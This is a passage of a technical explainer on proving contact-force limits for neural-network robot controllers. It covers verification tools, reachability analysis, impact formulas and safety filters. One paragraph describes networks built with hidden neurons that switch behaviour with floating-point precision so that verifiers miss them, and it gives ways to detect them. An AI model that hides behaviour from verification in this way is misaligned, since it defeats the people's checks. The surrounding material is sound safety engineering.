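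The verifier can instead cut the box of inputs. A smaller box gives each ReLU a narrower range, so the lines fit more closely. Li and colleagues describe a rule for choosing the cut: multiply the width of each input by its coefficient in the current linear bound, and halve the input with the largest product. In the bound 10(e + 2), the coefficient of v is zero, so the rule selects e. It selects e again for the upper half, which leaves three pieces:

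- For e from −1 to 0 the torque is at most 13.3 N·m.
- For e from 0 to 0.5 it is at most 18.
- For e from 0.5 to 1 it is at most 24.

Two cuts therefore prove the 25 N·m limit. Cutting e and then v would give a bound of exactly 25 N·m, and α,β-CROWN would keep cutting because it requires a strict inequality.

The program first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient from many starting points. If it finds none, it tries a single linear pass, and it splits only if that pass is inconclusive. It returns "unknown" if time runs out.

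### Exact encodings

A mixed-integer program states the same problem as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between −2 and 2 and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ 2δ,  y ≤ z + 2(1 − δ),  δ ∈ {0, 1}

The constraints force y = z if δ = 1 and y = 0 if δ = 0. A solver that maximises 10(y₁ + y₂) under these constraints returns 20. If δ can also take fractional values, the solver returns 30, because the constraints then allow y to be as large as z/2 + 1. Mixed-integer solvers start with this easier problem and then branch on δ, so they too use a form of branch and bound.

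A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. The engineer encodes each ReLU as "either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0", then uses the solver to search for values of e and v in the box that give τ > 25. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such values exist, which proves that τ never exceeds 25 in the box.

Exact methods always give an answer if they have enough time, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU whose sign is undecided, so 100 such ReLUs can give about 10³⁰ cases. Li and colleagues, some of whom develop α,β-CROWN, say that SMT and mixed-integer solvers also make little use of the parallel processing on graphics cards. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN combines the two approaches. It uses linear propagation to narrow the range of each ReLU's input, which settles the sign of many of them, and then uses a mixed-integer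 program.

The strength of a "verified" result depends on the method that produced it. Among the tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its "verified" answers as high-confidence but unsound. Two other tools have a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Verifiers also have bugs. The runner-up, vibecheck, was developed over two months with an AI coding assistant. A quick check, which the tool ACT performs on itself, is to run the network on many sample inputs and look for outputs outside the computed bounds, since any such output proves that the verifier is wrong.

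### Why a torque bound is not a force bound

Suppose that a clamp or a proof limits the shoulder of a planar arm to 40 N·m and the elbow to 20 N·m. Both links are 0.4 m long, the arm is at rest, and gravity is left out. Let q be the elbow angle, with q = 0 for a straight arm. Solving τ = JᵀF for the force at the tip gives a component across the upper link and a component along it:

F_across = (τ₁ − τ₂) / 0.4

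F_along = ((τ₁ − τ₂) cos q − τ₂) / (0.4 sin q)

For a given posture, the largest force always occurs with both torques at their limits, so only the combinations of signs need checking. In the postures below, the worst combination is τ₁ = 40 and τ₂ = −20. With the elbow at 90°, the force is 150 N across the link and 50 N along it, which combine to 158 N. At 10°, the component across the link is still 150 N, but the component along it is 1,139 N because sin q is small. In the last column, both torque limits are scaled down by the same factor until the largest force is 50 N.

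| Elbow angle | Largest force at the tip | Shoulder and elbow limits for 50 N |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 158 N | 12.6 and 6.3 N·m |
| 30° | 390 N | 5.1 and 2.6 N·m |
| 10° | about 1,150 N | 1.7 and 0.9 N·m |
| 5° | about 2,290 N | 0.9 and 0.4 N·m |

At 10°, the line of the largest force passes only 17 mm from the elbow and 35 mm from the shoulder, so small torques can balance a very large force. People use the same effect when they push a heavy object with nearly straight arms. However, the arm has only about 3 mm of reach left at that angle, so the full force builds up only against something stiff. Suppose the tip first touches a trapped hand at 10°, and the hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm. The hand would receive about 230 N by the time the arm is straight, still far above 50 N.

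As the elbow angle q approaches zero, the largest force grows without bound, so no fixed torque limit above zero keeps the force within 50 N in every posture. The claim must either exclude nearly straight postures or use a torque limit that depends on the posture. For the second option, the engineer can append the force equations to the network so that the verifier bounds the force directly. α,β-CROWN can handle these equations because it supports sine, cosine and division. The range of elbow angles must still stay away from zero, where the equations divide by zero.

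The contact force also depends on where the arm makes contact. An elbow torque of 20 N·m produces 50 N at the tip of the forearm but 200 N at a point 0.1 m from the elbow, where a finger could be caught between the links. Gravity also affects the force. If holding the arm up takes 15 N·m at the shoulder, a 40 N·m clamp leaves only 25 N·m for pressing upwards but allows the equivalent of 55 N·m downwards, because the arm's weight adds to the push.

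Clamping each joint's torque separately can also change the direction of the force. With the elbow at 90°, torques of 60 N·m at the shoulder and 20 N·m at the elbow produce a force of 112 N. Clamping the shoulder to 40 N·m reduces the force to 71 N and rotates it by 18°, so a push intended to run along a surface may now press into it. Scaling all the torques by the same factor keeps the direction, but the controller must first subtract the torque that holds the arm up and scale only the rest.

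All these figures leave out impact, friction and sensor error.

### Rounding and quantisation

The proofs above ignore rounding. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes image classifiers with neurons that detect this difference and switch the network's behaviour. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another's accuracy changed between the same two figures on the same graphics card and software when the batch size went from one image to ten, because batch size affects the order of additions. None of the ten verifier configurations in the experiments detected every hidden behaviour.

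An ordinary policy contains no such neurons, and an engineer can calculate how much margin its rounding errors need. By a standard result, if every step uses 32-bit numbers, the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever order the computer adds them in. Suppose the last layer adds 256 products whose absolute values total 1,000 N·m. The error is then at most about 0.015 N·m, plus errors from earlier layers. This is negligible if the proven maximum is 20 N·m and the limit is 25 N·m. The same formula also helps detect the trick above, because it allows an error of about 6 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, where the correct answer is 1. Unusually large weights that almost cancel are therefore a reason to distrust a proof.

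One alternative is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% and an incorrect one for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Rounding does cause the kind of error these tools are meant to find. For example, SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU-like steps, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and a slightly smaller value for an input about 0.000003 larger.

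According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, bound propagation can also be sound for the deployed network if the deployment always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier reproduces their order, precision and rounding exactly. Engineers can meet this condition more easily on a robot than in a cloud service, because they choose the robot's processor and run one input at a time. They have to repeat the proof whenever they change the compiler or the numerical library.

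Quantisation goes further than rounding because it changes the function that the network computes. Engineers store the weights with fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers, to make the network faster. If every weight in the two-ReLU network shifted by up to 2%, its maximum could rise from 20 to 21.2 N·m. That is still below the 25 N·m limit, but it would invalidate a proof that the torque never exceeds 20 N·m. The verifier should therefore analyse the quantised network. Integer arithmetic helps because the order of additions does not affect the result as long as no sum overflows. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions with integers, as a possible route to proofs that hold for the deployed network.

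The clamp avoids most of these problems because it acts on the deployed network's actual output, and comparing two numbers involves no rounding. It is therefore worth keeping even with a proof that it never engages.

### Which networks are within reach

The number of inputs often matters more than the number of parameters. The competition entries that Ladner and colleagues describe show the range of problems that researchers now attempt:

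| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and stability certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Aircraft taxiing with generated camera images | 203,000 | 4 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

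Each entry in this list is a problem posed to verification tools, and a tool may run out of time before solving it. The problems also differ in difficulty. Some of those for VGGNet-16 allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier.

The handover policy, with nine inputs and three outputs, belongs with the control problems at the top of the table. Halving the range of each input gives 512 boxes, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands at once. Dividing each range into four gives 262,144 boxes, which is still feasible. For an image with 3,072 values, halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore split on ReLUs, and they succeed mainly when the permitted change to the image is small.

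The verification questions for the vision transformers let every colour value vary by 1/255, which covers faint sensor noise but not the larger image changes that usually matter for a force limit. A hand that moves by 20 mm changes many pixels by much more than 1/255. Letting every colour value vary enough to include those changes would also include countless images that no camera would record.

One way to reduce the number of inputs the verifier has to handle is to put in front of the controller a second network that generates the camera image from a few quantities. In the aircraft taxiing problem, these are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the scene, so the verifier has four inputs instead of thousands. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so someone has to show separately that the real camera produces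 similar ones.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that the extra numbers for scene variation have no physical meaning, so the engineer has to choose wide limits for them and the set of images becomes far too large. The paper proposes a generator without them, but a wide range of physical states still produced a wide range of images and loose bounds on the actions. The tests used a simulated braking car and three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, all much simpler than a robot arm in contact with a hand.

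Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study manipulation in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*. They consider it intractable to propagate sets through the large network that processes the images. They leave that network unchanged and reduce its output to a few numbers, which a small second network turns into actions. They propagate zonotopes through the second network only, and train it to keep the resulting range of actions narrow. In simulated tasks with a slightly displaced camera, this training reduced how far the actions could deviate and preserved the robot's ability to do the tasks.

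Their method proves only that the second network's actions stay within a computed range if the few numbers stay within a given set. They sized that set by measuring how much the numbers changed when the camera moved in 180 held-out situations, then taking a value that covered 95% of the changes. There is no proof that the next image's numbers will stay inside the set, so the final bound is statistical. It limits how far the action departs from what the policy would have done with a correctly placed camera, so it does not help if that action was already too forceful.

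Vision-language-action models are even harder to verify, since many have billions of parameters and take both images and text as input. Research on these models also uses "verification" to mean checking proposed actions against a plan or instruction. In *Do What You Say* (2025), the robot's model proposes ten sequences of actions, a simulator plays each one out, and the general-purpose model GPT-4o judges from images whether the result matches the plan. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) trains a network to score how well each proposed action fits the instruction. Both methods help select a better action, but neither gives an upper bound on torque. Splitting off a small action network, as Huang and colleagues do, might allow a proof about the last stage of such a model, but the same gap would remain between the scene and the numbers that enter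 that stage. Until someone closes that gap, the bound on commanded torque for these policies has to come from the clamp or another component outside the network.

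## Proving the limit for the policy and robot together

A bound on the policy's output covers a single decision, but the gripper may reach a person's hand at a speed it built up over many earlier decisions. A closed-loop proof therefore has to cover the policy and the robot together over time. The usual method is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach and checks that the force stays within the limit throughout that set.

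### One control step after another

The calculation repeats five steps for every action of the policy:

1. Enclose all the states the system may be in when the policy reads its inputs. At the start of the run, these are the starting states in the claim.
2. Bound the policy's output over that enclosure by bound propagation, after widening the inputs by the largest sensing error.
3. Hold this range of actions constant until the next action, for example for 40 milliseconds, and propagate the equations of motion and the disturbances over that interval in much smaller time steps.
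4. Find the largest contact force in the enclosure at any moment of the interval, and compare it with the limit.
5. Take the enclosure at the end of the interval as the start of the next round.

If the force stays within the limit in every round, the limit holds for the whole run of the model. The fourth step must also cover the time between actions, because a collision with a hand can begin and end within 40 milliseconds.

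Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, carry out the third step with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The program computes the polynomial, guesses the interval, and passes both through the equations of motion once more. If the resulting error lies inside the guessed interval, that interval is a valid bound. Otherwise the program enlarges the interval and tries again.

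If these steps exchange only ranges, the link between the gripper's position and its movement is lost, and the computed bounds can become far too wide. Suppose the gripper is 100 to 110 mm from the hand, and every 40 milliseconds the policy moves it a tenth of the remaining distance. After the first move, the true range is 90 to 99 mm. A verifier that stores only ranges subtracts a movement of 10 to 11 mm from a distance of 100 to 110 mm and obtains 89 to 100 mm. With each move, the true range narrows by 10% while the computed one widens by 10%. After 25 moves, or one second, the true range is 0.7 mm wide and the computed one is 108 mm wide, which includes states with the gripper 46 mm inside the hand.

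The remedy is to keep the movement as a linear expression in the distance, with a small error. If the error is 0.2 mm either way per step, the range is 4.4 mm wide after one second. Shen and Chou point out that earlier tools typically converted everything to intervals between analyzing the network and analyzing the motion. Their method passes linear expressions between the two analyses instead.

### Why most proofs cover only seconds

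Even with this care, enclosures tend to widen. A tool has to cover a curved or tilted set with a simpler shape, and the extra corners of that shape become starting states for the next step. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured this wrapping effect in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, using a simulated rover with three state variables and a neural network that steers it. They computed the set of states from which the rover could hit an obstacle, first with NNV 2.0, which in this test drew a box around the set at every step, and then with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which solves an equation for the worst case on a grid of states and doesn't fit a shape around the set. The set from NNV 2.0 was 1.86 times as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi set over 0.5 seconds and 3.17 times as large over 2.5 seconds.

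The grid method is impractical for arms. With 100 points per variable, the rover's grid has a million points. An arm with seven joints has at least 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would need at least 10²⁸ points.

Simulating many runs takes less computation but does not give a bound. For a rover with a conventional controller, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state with random sensing errors. The runs missed many states from which the worst errors lead to a collision.

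The enclosures can grow much more over longer horizons. Shen and Chou compared their enclosures for a simulated quadrotor and its neural controller with the set that dense sampling found. The median enclosure had 1.9 times the volume of the sampled set at the basic horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. Those medians exclude the 42% of runs in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces along the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced the ratio from 18.6 to 6.2 and the share of infinite cases to 24%.

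### What the tools could prove in 2026

An annual competition gives the best overview of closed-loop verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 problems on the same hardware. One tool, CROWN-Reach, extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops. The table shows some of the results.

| System | State variables | Time covered | Results |
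|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Verified: all four tools, 0.1–3.2 s |
| Two-link pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | Verified: CROWN-Reach 67 s, JuliaReach 825 s. Unknown: CORA |
| Two-link pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 0.4 s | Falsified: three tools, 0.4–5.6 s |
| Mobile robot, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Verified: CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s |
| Mobile robot, training on sets of states | 4 | 6 s | Verified: CORA 2.3 s, JuliaReach 7.6 s, CROWN-Reach 22 s, immrax 33 s |
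| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Verified: CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s. Unknown: JuliaReach |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Verified: CORA 227 s, for a smaller starting set only |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown: CORA, JuliaReach |

The two-link pendulum comes closest to a robot arm because it has a motor at each joint, but it swings freely and touches nothing. CROWN-Reach had to split the set of starting states into 225 pieces to verify one second of motion. The controller labeled "more robust" had to stay within tighter bounds and exceeded them, so a controller with that label from training still needs to be verified.

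The difficulty seems to depend on how often the controller acts as well as on the number of state variables. The cart has a third as many state variables as the quadrotor, but its controller acts every 20 milliseconds, or 500 rounds in 10 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the enclosures looser. A 10-second handover has 250 rounds at the policy's rate, or 10,000 if the proof also models each update of a low-level controller that runs at 1,000 updates per second.

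Training sometimes affects verification time more than the choice of tool does. For the mobile robot, CORA took 412 seconds with the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds with one trained on sets of states.

The timing in the model also has to match the robot's. The tool immrax models a network that reacts continuously, while the other three tools model one that holds each action until the next. On a single pendulum, those three verified the controller and immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct because the tools analyzed different systems.

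The competition's networks have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The list of verified, falsified and unknown results is essentially the same as in 2025. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time for the two-link pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

In other work from 2026, Shen and Chou handled larger systems. They enclosed two seconds of motion of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in 0.2 seconds on a graphics card. For a simulated planar arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, they took 0.39 seconds to compute an enclosure for one second of motion, after splitting the starting set into 512 pieces. The enclosure of the arm's tip was still 1.4 to 1.5 times as wide as the set reached by 100,000 samples. Sampling underestimates the true set, so the real excess is somewhat smaller.

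In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) study controllers that compute each action by gradient descent, improving a guess a few times before using it. They treat each improvement as an extra step of the system and propagate Taylor models through it. They test this on a planar quadrotor and a pole on a cart, over at most five seconds. The formulas grow quickly. For the cart, the gradient for a single action has more than 31,000 terms in its numerator.

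None of the 12 competition problems includes a manipulator touching anything, and neither Shen and Chou nor Le and colleagues prove a bound on contact force. Shen and Chou include a task where a real arm pushes a T-shaped object, but their guarantee concerns where the object may move according to a model learned from data and does not include force. They list contact-rich dynamics as an open challenge for their method.

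### Why contact is hard

Contact makes the robot a hybrid system, which switches between different sets of equations. While the gripper is in the air, only the motors and gravity act on the arm. Once it touches the hand, a contact force appears, and the gripper's finger may stick to the skin or slide along it. Each of these conditions is called a mode, and the rule that triggers a switch between modes, such as the distance between gripper and hand reaching zero, is called a guard.

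An enclosure usually reaches the guard gradually, with part of it touching the hand while the rest is still in the air, so the tool has to split it at the guard and follow the two parts with different equations. The claim for the handover lets the hand be anywhere in a 300 mm cube. A gripper moving at 0.30 m/s takes one second to cross that distance, so first contact could fall in any of 25 policy steps. Each step can start a new branch, and each branch can split again when a finger bounces or begins to slide. Two fingers that can each be free, sticking or sliding have nine combinations of modes. Merging branches limits their number but produces a larger enclosure.

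Stiff contact turns small position uncertainties into large force uncertainties. If the contact behaves like a spring of 100 newtons per millimetre, every millimetre of excess width in the enclosure adds 100 newtons to the computed force. The 4.4 mm range from the earlier example is excellent for avoiding obstacles, but here it would leave an uncertainty of 440 newtons.

Linear bounds are also loose at the surface. The contact force is the stiffness times max(0, penetration), which is a ReLU with a very steep slope. If the finger's position is uncertain by 1 mm either way around the surface, the linear upper bound on this ReLU allows 50 newtons when the finger has only just reached the skin. Splitting the range at the surface removes this overestimate but adds another branch.

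A perfectly rigid contact model avoids the steep slope, but it cannot represent a force limit because the arm's speed drops to zero instantly. A 4 kg arm that stops from 0.30 metres per second delivers an impulse of 1.2 newton-seconds in zero time, so the force is infinite. The model must include some compliance for a limit of 50 N to be meaningful.

Friction adds another discontinuity. In the standard model, a sliding finger feels a sideways force equal to a coefficient μ times the normal force, and this force reverses when the direction of sliding reverses. At zero sliding speed, it can take any value between the two extremes. Taylor models, as Le and colleagues define them, require differentiable functions, so the tool has to treat sticking and sliding as separate modes or replace friction with a bounded unknown force. The second choice is simple and safe, but it overestimates the range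 of possible forces. If the limit applies to the total force, friction also adds to the force being limited. With μ = 0.5, the total is up to 12% above the normal force.

### An impact with the motors still pushing

For a simple enough contact, a formula can replace the enclosure during the collision. The energy balance for a trapped hand has already given the peak force, and the equation of motion adds the timing. Let an arm of mass m reach a trapped body part of stiffness k at speed v, while the motors push with a constant force P. If x is the compression, Newton's second law gives

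m ẍ = P − kx,  with x = 0 and ẋ = v at first touch.

With ω = √(k/m), the solution is

x(t) = P/k + (v/ω) sin ωt − (P/k) cos ωt

The sine and cosine terms have the same frequency, so together they form a single oscillation whose amplitude is the square root of the sum of their squares. The largest compression is therefore

x_max = P/k + √((P/k)² + (v/ω)²)

Multiplying by k, and using k²/ω² = mk, gives the peak force:

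F = P + √(P² + mkv²)

This is the earlier formula with T = ½mv².

Take m = 4 kg, v up to 0.30 m/s, k up to 100 kN/m and P up to 40 N. The formula increases with each of the four quantities, so the worst case has all of them at their maximum and no search is necessary:

F = 40 + √(40² + 4 × 100,000 × 0.30²) = 40 + √37,600 ≈ 234 N

The impact alone would produce 190 N, and a sudden 40 N push at zero speed would produce 80 N. The table shows how the bound changes when one quantity varies and the others stay at their maximum.

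| Quantity | Value in the bound | Peak if it is half as large | Peak if it is 10% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact speed v | 0.30 m/s | 143 N | 253 N |
| Stiffness k | 100 kN/m | 180 N | 243 N |
| Mass m | 4 kg | 180 N | 243 N |
| Motor push P | 40 N | 211 N | 239 N |

Contact speed matters most because it is squared in the formula, so proving a tighter bound on it helps more than measuring tissue stiffness more accurately. To meet the handover's 50 N limit, however, the push must be reduced first, because it exceeds the limit even at zero speed.

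The force peaks 11 milliseconds after first touch, and the arm leaves the body part after 22. A verifier that checked the force only every 40 milliseconds could miss the whole collision. A crude simulation with the same time step would instead overestimate the force, at 1,200 N, because it would move the arm 12 mm into the body part before calculating any force.

The formula assumes a constant push, but a policy can change its action during the contact. If the push varies between 0 and P, the bound still holds for the first compression, because a weaker push puts less energy into the spring. The rebound is more dangerous. Suppose the motors push with 40 N until the peak, stop while the spring throws the arm back, and push again once the arm is in the air. The arm leaves at 0.37 m/s and returns at the same speed, and the second impact reaches 277 N. The claim therefore needs a limit on speed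 at every touch, including those after a bounce.

### Proofs without a time limit

It is hard to prove a limit on speed at every contact with reachability analysis, because a robot at a workbench may run for hours and the computed enclosure of its possible states widens over time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes a method based on differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about programs that combine decisions with continuous motion. The method relies mainly on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every pass through the control loop preserves. By induction, the condition holds however long the robot runs, so there is no need to carry an enclosure forward through time.

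In this method, an engineer first writes a control envelope, which lists the actions permitted in each state, and proves in the logic that any controller within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. A technique called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the action. Finally, a network verifier proves that the network's action satisfies the formula in every state where the invariant holds. Teuber and colleagues show that the envelope's guarantee then carries over to the network. Their running example is a car that must never hit the one in front.

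A gripper that approaches a motionless hand is a similar problem. Let d be the distance to the hand, v the approach speed, v_c the highest permitted speed at contact, and b a deceleration that the arm can always achieve. A suitable invariant, for a gripper that is moving towards the hand, is

v² ≤ v_c² + 2bd

It means that full braking would bring the speed down to v_c by the time the gripper arrives. If the policy selects an acceleration a and keeps it for a time T, the condition must still be true at the end of that time:

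(v + aT)² ≤ v_c² + 2b(d − vT − ½aT²)

For a gripper 100 mm from the hand and moving at 0.50 m/s, with v_c = 0.30 m/s, b = 1 m/s² and T = 40 milliseconds, the inequality reduces to a ≤ 0. The policy may therefore hold the gripper's speed or brake, but not accelerate. Full braking always satisfies the inequality if the invariant was true before, so the policy always has a permitted action.

The verifier now only has to prove that the network's acceleration satisfies the inequality whenever the invariant holds. Like the torque bounds for the network alone, this statement concerns a single decision, but proving it gives a guarantee for any number of steps. The statement contains squares and products, which most network verifiers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues add a procedure named Mosaic. It splits the query into simpler ones with linear constraints and uses exact reasoning to rule out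 false counterexamples.

Together with the impact formula, this completes the argument for the one-dimensional arm. The invariant keeps the speed at or below 0.30 m/s at every touch, including after a rebound, so the force of each of these impacts is at most 234 N. If the arm turns round while it is still pressing on the hand, it starts the next compression from rest, and the peak force is at most 2P, or 80 N. The proof doesn't require reachability analysis through the moment of contact.

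The argument depends on conditions that a real arm may not meet. The hand must be still, or its speed must be included in v. The policy must receive the true distance, or the formula must allow for the largest error in it. The arm must be able to brake at the rate b in every posture. Since the handover policy outputs displacements, the model must also include the low-level controller's response to them.

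Teuber and colleagues applied their method to cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance and steering, none of which involves contact. For the aircraft, they proved safety without a time limit in some scenarios and listed the regions with counterexamples in others, while the competition's version of that problem covers ten seconds. Differential dynamic logic can express contact because its programs allow jumps and choices between equations. Finding an invariant for an arm with several joints is the difficult part, and the method starts from an envelope that someone has already proved.

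A barrier certificate is another way to obtain a proof without a time limit. It is a function B of the state that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one. If B cannot increase wherever it equals zero, no run can cross from the safe side to the unsafe side. For the impact with a constant push, energy gives such a function:

B = ½mẋ² + ½kx² − Px − ½mv²

B is zero at the fastest permitted touch and stays constant during the contact, so kx cannot exceed P + √(P² + mkv²). If the push falls below P during the rebound, B increases, and a verifier would find this counterexample, which corresponds to the 277 N case.

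For a learned controller, engineers often train B as a second network and then check its conditions over a region of states. The region where B is at most zero is rarely a box, so the engineer encloses it in one and checks that every state in the box either lies outside the region or satisfies the condition, as with "within 50 mm of the hand". Li and colleagues warn that even a valid certificate usually fails a check that requires the condition everywhere in the box. In continuous time the condition also involves the gradient of B, which α,β-CROWN can bound by adding the gradient calculation to the network. A robot that acts only every 40 milliseconds needs a version of the condition that covers the whole interval, as the envelope for the gripper does.

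In 2024, Teuber and colleagues judged that verification of barrier certificates in continuous time had not progressed beyond simple linear control functions, because it requires proving nonlinear conditions. Li and colleagues describe support for products, sines and gradients, which removes part of this obstacle. The number of state variables remains a problem. A seven-joint arm has 14, not counting those of the hand. Halving the range of each variable gives 16,384 boxes, which a graphics card can process in one batch, but dividing each range into four gives 268 million.

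## Checking each motion before it runs

A safety filter avoids this growth in boxes because it leaves the network out of the proof. The policy may request any motion, and the filter checks only that motion, shortly before the robot starts it. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed such a filter in papers from 2015 onwards. Their filter adds a braking manoeuvre to each requested motion and verifies the two together. If they pass, the robot carries out the next step of the motion; otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

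### The induction argument

The proof that this method works indefinitely uses induction over control steps. At the start of every step, the robot must have a verified braking motion that begins in its current state, ends at a standstill and stays within the force limit throughout.

1. The robot starts at a standstill, and its verified manoeuvre is to stay there.
2. During each step, the computer takes the motion that the policy wants for the following step, plans a new braking manoeuvre from the end of it, and checks both.
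3. If both pass, the robot carries out the requested motion, and the new braking manoeuvre becomes the verified one.
4. If either fails, the robot begins the braking manoeuvre it already holds. One step later, the rest of that manoeuvre is still verified.

Either way, the robot enters the next step with a verified manoeuvre, so the same argument applies at every later step, regardless of how the policy chose the motion. *Safety Control of Robots under Computed Torque Control Using Reachable Sets* (Pereira and Althoff, 2015) treats a late result as a failed check, so a slow computer makes the robot brake more often but does not make it less safe. The check also requires the joint torques to stay within limits, because the motors must be able to carry out the braking manoeuvre.

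The fourth step works only because each check covers everything the person may do until the robot has stopped. The computer encloses every body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and expands it at the highest speed the claim permits, so the check already accounts for a person who turns towards the robot while it is braking.

The gripper's invariant in the previous section uses the same idea, that full braking would always slow the arm in time, but the proof had to show this for every state. The filter checks only the robot's current state by computing one braking motion, which remains feasible for an arm with seven joints.

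### Braking along the path

An emergency stop that swerves could hit something the original path avoided. Beckert, Pereira and Althoff (2017), in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, therefore stop the arm along the path it was already following. They describe the path as a function of a parameter s that normally advances at the rate of real time. The computer reduces that rate to zero to brake and raises it back to one to recover. In their recordings, the safety check flipped rapidly between safe and unsafe while a person stood close, so the robot slowed just enough to keep passing the check. The motion stayed smooth because each flip changed only the jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes.

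Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, placed this filter beneath a learned policy. The policy chose new target joint angles every 200 milliseconds, while the filter ran every 4 milliseconds. They assume a person can move at 2 metres per second, so a hand can travel 400 mm between policy actions but only 8 mm between checks.

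The filter brakes the arm harder than ordinary motion allows so that the robot can keep working with people much closer to it. With their settings, a joint turning at 2 radians per second needs about 1.1 seconds to stop within the gentle limits for ordinary motion, and a person could cover 2.3 metres in that time. Stopping within the physical limits of the motors takes 0.23 seconds, in which the person could cover 0.45 metres.

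### The premise that stopping is safe

The induction proves that the robot can always stop in time. Thumm and Althoff assume, following the safety standard, that a stopped robot is safe. Their filter allows contact with the robot only after it has stopped.

Thumm and Althoff tested the filter in simulation, with a recording of a person walking up to a table and using a wrench. Without the filter, a policy trained to reach random goals hit the person in about 20% of episodes. With the filter, the robot never touched the person while it was moving. Both policies reached about 65% of their goals. In roughly 10% of the filtered episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff call a safe collision. The recorded person could not react to the robot, so people who can see it and react would probably collide with it less often. In a second experiment, the person blocked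 the direct route to the goal. The filtered policy learned to go around the person, while the unfiltered one still caused collisions in about a quarter of episodes at the end of training.

Stopping can also cause harm. An arm that stops while pressing a hand against a table keeps the hand trapped. If it stops while supporting a load that a person is sliding out of its grip, the person may end up holding the weight. Pereira and Althoff use what the standards call a category 2 stop, in which the motors stay powered and hold the arm in place. This lets work resume quickly, but the stopped arm resists anyone who tries to push it away.

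A filter that forbids contact with a moving robot makes it impossible for the robot to hand a person a screw. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots alongside people, added a mode that slows the robot to 5 mm per second before any contact. This mode permits a handover, although the last 100 mm to the palm would take 20 seconds at that speed.

### Predicting the force of an impact

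A less restrictive filter has to calculate how hard a contact would be. Liu and Althoff (2021), in *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, accept a motion if at every moment one of three conditions holds:

- the robot is at a standstill
- the robot and the person cannot touch
- the largest force that a contact could produce stays within the limits.

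For the last condition, they model the hand and gripper as masses joined by springs and dampers, using separate models for a free hand and a trapped one. The computer starts both models from every possible collision speed during braking, including up to 2 metres per second from the movement of a free hand, and computes the reachable set of forces. They obtained the parameters and error margins from 84 real collisions. The peak force had to stay below 220 N and the sustained force below 140 N.

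In one experiment, a person's hand blocked the path of a six-joint arm and then collided with the arm. The measured force never exceeded the predicted maximum. With motion tracking, the arm ran at full speed even with the hand less than a metre away, and slowed down only when the predicted force reached the limit. Without tracking, the computer had to allow for a collision at any moment, so the arm stayed slow throughout.

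This is the most direct check of a force limit in the series, but it covers only collisions between a blunt gripper and one hand, the first author's. The model combines the hand with one controller, so changing the controller's stiffness invalidates the model. Covering a whole body would require new collision tests for every body part.

### What SARA shield checks

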